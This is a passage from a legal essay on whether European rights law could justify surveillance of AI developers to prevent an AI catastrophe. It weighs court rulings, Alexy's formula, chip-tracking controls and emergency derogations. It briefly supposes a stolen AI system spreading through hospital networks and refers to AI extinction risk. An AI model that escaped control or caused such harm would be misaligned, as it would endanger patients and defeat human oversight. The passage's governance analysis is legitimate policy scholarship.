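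If researchers in one country wrote 3,000 papers a year that claimed some saving in training, and each took two days to assess, the state would need about 27 full-time reviewers. These reviewers would need enough expertise to recognise an important method, and AI companies would be trying to hire the same people. Companies could avoid the review by not publishing, as they often do already, so most of the burden would fall on universities.

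An order covering a single paper would be easier to defend. German patent law offers a model. If an application describes an invention that is a state secret, the patent office can prohibit its publication, and the inventor may be entitled to compensation. A comparable AI law could cover, for example, a recipe for retraining a freely available model to design pathogens. The authority would have to show what harm the recipe made possible, and the researcher could ask a court to lift the order. Before issuing an order, the authority could ask the researcher to discuss the paper with an ethics committee, which might find that she could leave out the training data and two settings and publish the rest.

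## Can the risk of a catastrophe justify monitoring that would otherwise fail?

European courts judge monitoring partly by the harm the state wants to prevent. In most cases so far, that harm was murder, terrorism, espionage or fraud. Some AI researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone. On that basis, a government could argue that courts should accept measures against this danger that they would reject for any other purpose.

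### The argument for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for far-reaching surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would have used one, whatever the punishment.

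Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no effective global government exists, and some people have destructive motives. If a black ball resembled the easy bomb, states would need to be able to stop practically anyone in time. Bostrom imagines a world in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers step in when the software raises an alarm. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world economic output.

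Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, so a government relying on his argument would have to show that AI is this kind of technology and that only surveillance of people would contain it. He also warns that such a surveillance system could entrench a tyranny.

Expert estimates of the danger differ widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates from people who work or have worked at leading AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes older ones, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a survey question in 2023.

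| Who | When | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | By 2025 | A catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
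| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | By October 2026 | Extinction, with no period given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Even a 5% risk would be extraordinary by the standards of any other industry. But these estimates are personal judgments about something that has never happened, and they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. They also don't show which developers are dangerous or how far surveillance would lower the risk, and a court would want to know both.

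### What the duty to protect life requires

Article 2 of the Convention requires states to protect people's lives as well as not to take them, so a government could try to present surveillance as a legal duty.

The European Court of Human Rights set out the basic test in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In 1988 he shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The Court held that a state breaches Article 2 if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone's criminal acts, and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers.

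The family lost. The Court rejected their argument that the police should have searched the teacher's home, because the police reasonably believed they lacked the suspicion that a search required. According to *Osman*, the guarantees of Article 8 are among the legitimate limits on police work, so the duty to protect life does not override the rules on surveillance.

Later judgments extended the duty to threats against the public. *Tagayeva and Others v Russia* (2017) concerned the 2004 school siege in Beslan. The authorities had known for at least several days that terrorists planned to attack a school or similar building in the area on about 1 September, and the Court held that they had done too little to prevent the attack. Strasbourg Observers (2017) contrasts this with the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, where the Court had found no evidence of advance warning.

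*Kotilainen and Others v Finland* (2020) is closer to the AI debate. A student shot ten people dead at a college in Kauhajoki. The day before, police had interviewed him about videos he had posted online and let him keep his gun. The Court did not think the police should have recognised a real and immediate risk to life. It still found a violation, because taking away the gun would have been a reasonable precaution with little effect on his rights. A government could use this reasoning to defend controls on dangerous equipment, but the reasoning offers much less support for reading people's messages.

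In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes heatwaves more dangerous. The Court found a violation of Article 8 and left open whether Article 2 applied. It said Article 2 applies only if the risk is "real and imminent", which in this context means a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life that is close enough to the person and in time. The Court gave climate protection considerable weight, partly because the harm is grave and may become irreversible. States therefore have less discretion over whether to act and what to aim for, but they keep wide discretion over the means.

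Someone who sued a European government for neglecting AI risk could use much of this judgment. It confirms that states must regulate dangerous activities according to the level of risk, including their licensing, security and supervision, and that they need not wait for complete data. But the Strasbourg judges could rely on UN climate panel reports, evidence of heat deaths, and emission targets that states had already accepted. A claimant in an AI case would have the estimates in the table but no comparable international commitment. Even if she won, the government could probably meet its duty by regulating companies.

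None of these judgments required a state to put people under surveillance. The Court came closest in 2008, in an Article 8 case against Finland. Somebody had posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the person responsible. The Court held that Finland should have made this possible, but the duty concerned identifying one suspect after an offence. The EU's Court of Justice said in the Dwyer case that a state's duties to protect people cannot justify storing the metadata of practically the entire population.

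### The German search for "sleepers"

Three of the pilots in the 11 September 2001 attacks had lived in Hamburg. German police forces then searched for other "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they act. Police in North Rhine-Westphalia looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from certain countries with mainly Muslim populations. They used records from universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners.

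In that state alone, the police received data on about 5.2 million people, and computer matching reduced these to about 11,000. Forces across Germany sent nearly 32,000 records to a joint file at the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with other data, such as lists of people with pilot's licences. As far as the Federal Constitutional Court could establish, the search found no sleepers.

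On 4 April 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of a Moroccan student who had complained about a police dragnet search. It accepted that the more serious the threatened harm, the less probable it has to be before the state may act. But however grave the harm, the state still needs facts that show it is sufficiently probable. The police may run a dragnet search only if there is a concrete danger to an interest such as life or the security of the state. The general threat since September 2001 was not enough without further facts, such as indications that people in Germany were preparing an attack.

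Judge Evelyn Haas dissented, arguing that the interference was minor for most of the people involved and that the majority had left the state largely defenceless. Her objection is strongest for dangers that give no warning. Sleepers avoid attracting attention, and an AI accident might also happen without warning. But the result of the search supports the majority, because without specific facts the police had only a profile that fitted thousands of harmless students.

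An AI version of such a search might compare lists of computer science graduates with sales of graphics cards and unusually high electricity bills. Hubinger's estimate could not justify that search under the 2006 decision, because the estimate describes only a general threat, however grave. If intelligence indicated that a group in Germany was preparing to use an AI model against waterworks and had rented chips under false names, that might justify a search limited to chip-rental customers who fitted those facts.

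### Weighing a small probability of an enormous harm

The strict form of proportionality asks whether a measure achieves enough to outweigh the harm it does to rights. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy expressed this weighing as a formula, shown here in simplified notation:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

Values marked 1 concern the right that the measure restricts, here developers' privacy and freedom of research, and values marked 2 concern the interest it protects, here human life. I₁ is how seriously the measure would harm the right, and I₂ is how seriously life would suffer without the measure. A is the general importance of each interest, and R is the reliability of the evidence. Alexy gives I and A the values 1, 2 or 4, for light, moderate and serious. R is 1 for reliable evidence, ½ for plausible evidence and ¼ for a claim that is merely not evidently false. If W is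 above 1, the right prevails. If W is below 1, the measure is justified, and if it is exactly 1, parliament may choose.

The table assumes that losing lives is a serious harm (I₂ = 4), that life has twice the general importance of developers' rights (A₂ = 2, A₁ = 1), and that the interference is certain (R₁ = 1).

| Measure | Interference (I₁) | Evidence that it protects life (R₂) | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
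| Secret surveillance of all developers, on a speculative threat | 4 | ¼ | 2 | Developers' rights prevail |
| Secret surveillance of all developers, on a plausible threat | 4 | ½ | 1 | Parliament may choose |
| Secret surveillance of one developer, on reliable evidence of a planned attack | 4 | 1 | ½ | Justified |
| A duty to report very large training runs, on a speculative threat | 1 | ¼ | ½ | Justified |

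The formula can organise an argument but cannot replace one, because somebody has to choose the values. If life counted for four times as much as developers' rights, the result in the top row would also fall to 1. The table does show why a court could accept a reporting duty but reject secret surveillance on the same weak evidence, and how much depends on whether experts regard the danger as plausible or speculative. In R₂, a court would have to consider both whether the disaster is likely and whether the measure would prevent it. Even a country that monitored its own developers perfectly would still be exposed to a dangerous model trained elsewhere.

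Alexy's scale stops at 4, so one person's death and the extinction of humanity could both count as "serious". Somebody who shares Bostrom's concerns could reasonably object that this ignores the most important feature of the risk, its size. Suppose the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and monitoring every developer in the EU would lower it to 0.99%. This would save 45,000 lives on average among the EU's roughly 450 million people. Few courts would dismiss a measure with that benefit if they believed the figures.

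But the same arithmetic can justify almost anything. In 2013 Bostrom used a figure of 10¹⁶ possible future lives on Earth. If all of them count, a measure with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction saves 10 million lives on average, enough to outweigh imprisoning every AI developer in Europe. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas warned in the 1990s that rights lose their special protection once judges treat them as values to weigh against other values. With numbers this large, anyone could justify a measure by describing a large enough disaster, however poor the evidence.

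The calculation must also include the risks of surveillance. Bostrom accepts that total surveillance could help a tyranny last. If a tiny chance of extinction is weighted by all its future victims, a tiny chance of permanent tyranny must be too, and the result then depends on which of two unknown probabilities is larger. The 2006 dragnet decision avoids this comparison by requiring facts that make the danger sufficiently probable before any weighing begins. The size of the harm can lower that threshold, but not to almost nothing.

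### Is any part of a right exempt from weighing?

Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any limit on a right to respect that right's essence. On this reading, part of every right stays protected whatever the state hopes to prevent. Bostrom's imagined system of cameras and microphones would clearly compromise the essence of private life, as generalised access to messages did in *Schrems*, so under the Charter no estimate of AI risk could justify it.

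German law has similar limits. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a power to shoot down hijacked aircraft with innocent passengers on board, although using it might have saved many more people on the ground. In a 2004 judgment on bugging homes, the court held that even overriding public interests cannot justify intruding on the most intimate core of private life. Conversations about planned crimes fall outside that core, as would most of a developer's code and laboratory notes.

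Scholars disagree about whether the essence of a right is exempt from weighing. *Preserving the Essence of Fundamental Rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter* describes the dispute between an absolute theory, in which the essence is a fixed core, and a relative theory, in which it is whatever remains after a proportionate limitation and so adds nothing to the weighing. Alexy takes the relative view. The title of another study, *The Essence of Rights: An Unreliable Boundary?* (2019), raises a practical doubt, since courts have no clear method for identifying the core.

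The absolute theory fits *Schrems* better, but it protects developers less than they might hope. Even the Data Retention Directive left the essence of private life intact, and a register, a background check or a wiretap on one suspect would be even further from violating it. The theory therefore blocks the most extreme measures and leaves nearly all the realistic ones to the ordinary proportionality test.

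### Controlling chips instead of people

Before a court weighs the risk of catastrophe against the intrusion, the state has to show that no milder measure would work as well. For now, the biggest obstacle to justifying surveillance of AI developers is that the state might be able to monitor chips instead. Training the most capable models takes a great many specialised chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number for a leading model at 10,000 or even 100,000. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips.

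Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how governments could halt dangerous training by banning training runs above a certain amount of computation, moving all large groups of chips to monitored data centres and tracking new chips from the factory. A government that can prevent a dangerous training run by inspecting a data centre does not need to read the engineers' private messages. As long as such controls work, secret surveillance of the whole profession fails the necessity test.

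They may not work forever. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The eight-card machine in the Cologne example would need about 400 years to train a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today. If the requirement fell threefold each year, then after about five and a half years the same machine could train an equally capable model within a year. If it fell sixtyfold each year, the machine could do so after about a year and a half. For a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today, the corresponding periods are about 9.6 and 2.6 years.

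These periods may be too short. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains depend on scale, so developers with large clusters benefit more than people with a few chips. If so, limits on computing power might also slow the discovery of better methods. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits would slow such progress dramatically. A government that claimed chip controls had failed would need current measurements, because their effectiveness could change within a couple of years.

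Barnett thinks that chip controls would have to include restrictions on research if governments wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. He suggests that governments could enforce these restrictions by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would seriously interfere with academic freedom, but researchers would know about the interviews and could challenge them in court. So even if hardware controls were no longer enough, the state would have to explain why open interviews would be inadequate before it turned to secret surveillance.

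In Barnett's most worrying example, a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Necessity would then be easier to show, because inspecting data centres would no longer prevent the danger. But the state would have to monitor far more people, perhaps everyone with a gaming computer rather than a few thousand specialists. If 10 million people in a country owned a suitable card and 10 of them were dangerous, the state would be monitoring a million people for each dangerous one. Monitoring on that scale would make the final weighing harder for the state to win.

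Monitoring people could also become less useful. Once someone has published a dangerous model, others can run it on a few chips without doing any research. If AI systems come to do most AI research, as Barnett warns, interviews with human researchers would reveal little about that research.

### Declaring an emergency

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state derogate from (suspend) some of its obligations "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, must respect its other duties under international law, and must inform the Council of Europe, the organisation to which all Convention states belong. It can derogate from Articles 8 and 10, but never from the ban on torture or the rule against punishment without law.

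After September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport. It held them without trial and for no fixed period, and 11 of them brought the case of *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009).

The Grand Chamber accepted that there was an emergency, although al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain and no other Convention state had derogated. It said that a state does not have to wait for disaster to strike, which would help a government that wanted to act before an AI catastrophe. But the Court found a violation, because detaining only foreigners without trial was disproportionate and discriminatory. British citizens could pose the same threat, and the government had not found it necessary to detain them without trial. An emergency law that put only foreign AI researchers under surveillance would probably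 have the same flaw.

The applicants also argued that an emergency has to be temporary. The Court replied that its case law had never expressly required this and noted that earlier British measures in Northern Ireland had lasted for years, though an emergency's length can affect whether the response is proportionate. Article 15 therefore does not automatically exclude a long-term risk from AI, but such a risk fits it badly. The British government could end its derogation over Northern Ireland when the violence declined. Knowledge of how to build a dangerous model does not disappear, so a derogation based on it might never end and could become ordinary law.

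A government would also have to show that its ordinary powers were inadequate. In 2020, ten states notified the Council of Europe that they were derogating from the Convention because of Covid-19. Most European states, including Germany, France and Italy, did not derogate, since the Convention already allows proportionate limits on privacy and movement to protect health.

In the EU, a derogation under Article 15 of the Convention would give a government little extra power over telecoms and cloud companies. The Charter has no equivalent provision, so the data retention rulings would still apply, including their exception for national security.

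Article 15 would fit a short crisis much better. If a stolen AI system were spreading through hospital networks and shutting them down, a state might derogate from Article 8 for a few weeks so that investigators could search connected computers without waiting for separate warrants. The state would have to end the searches once the networks were secure, and people whose computers had been searched should then be able to take it to court.
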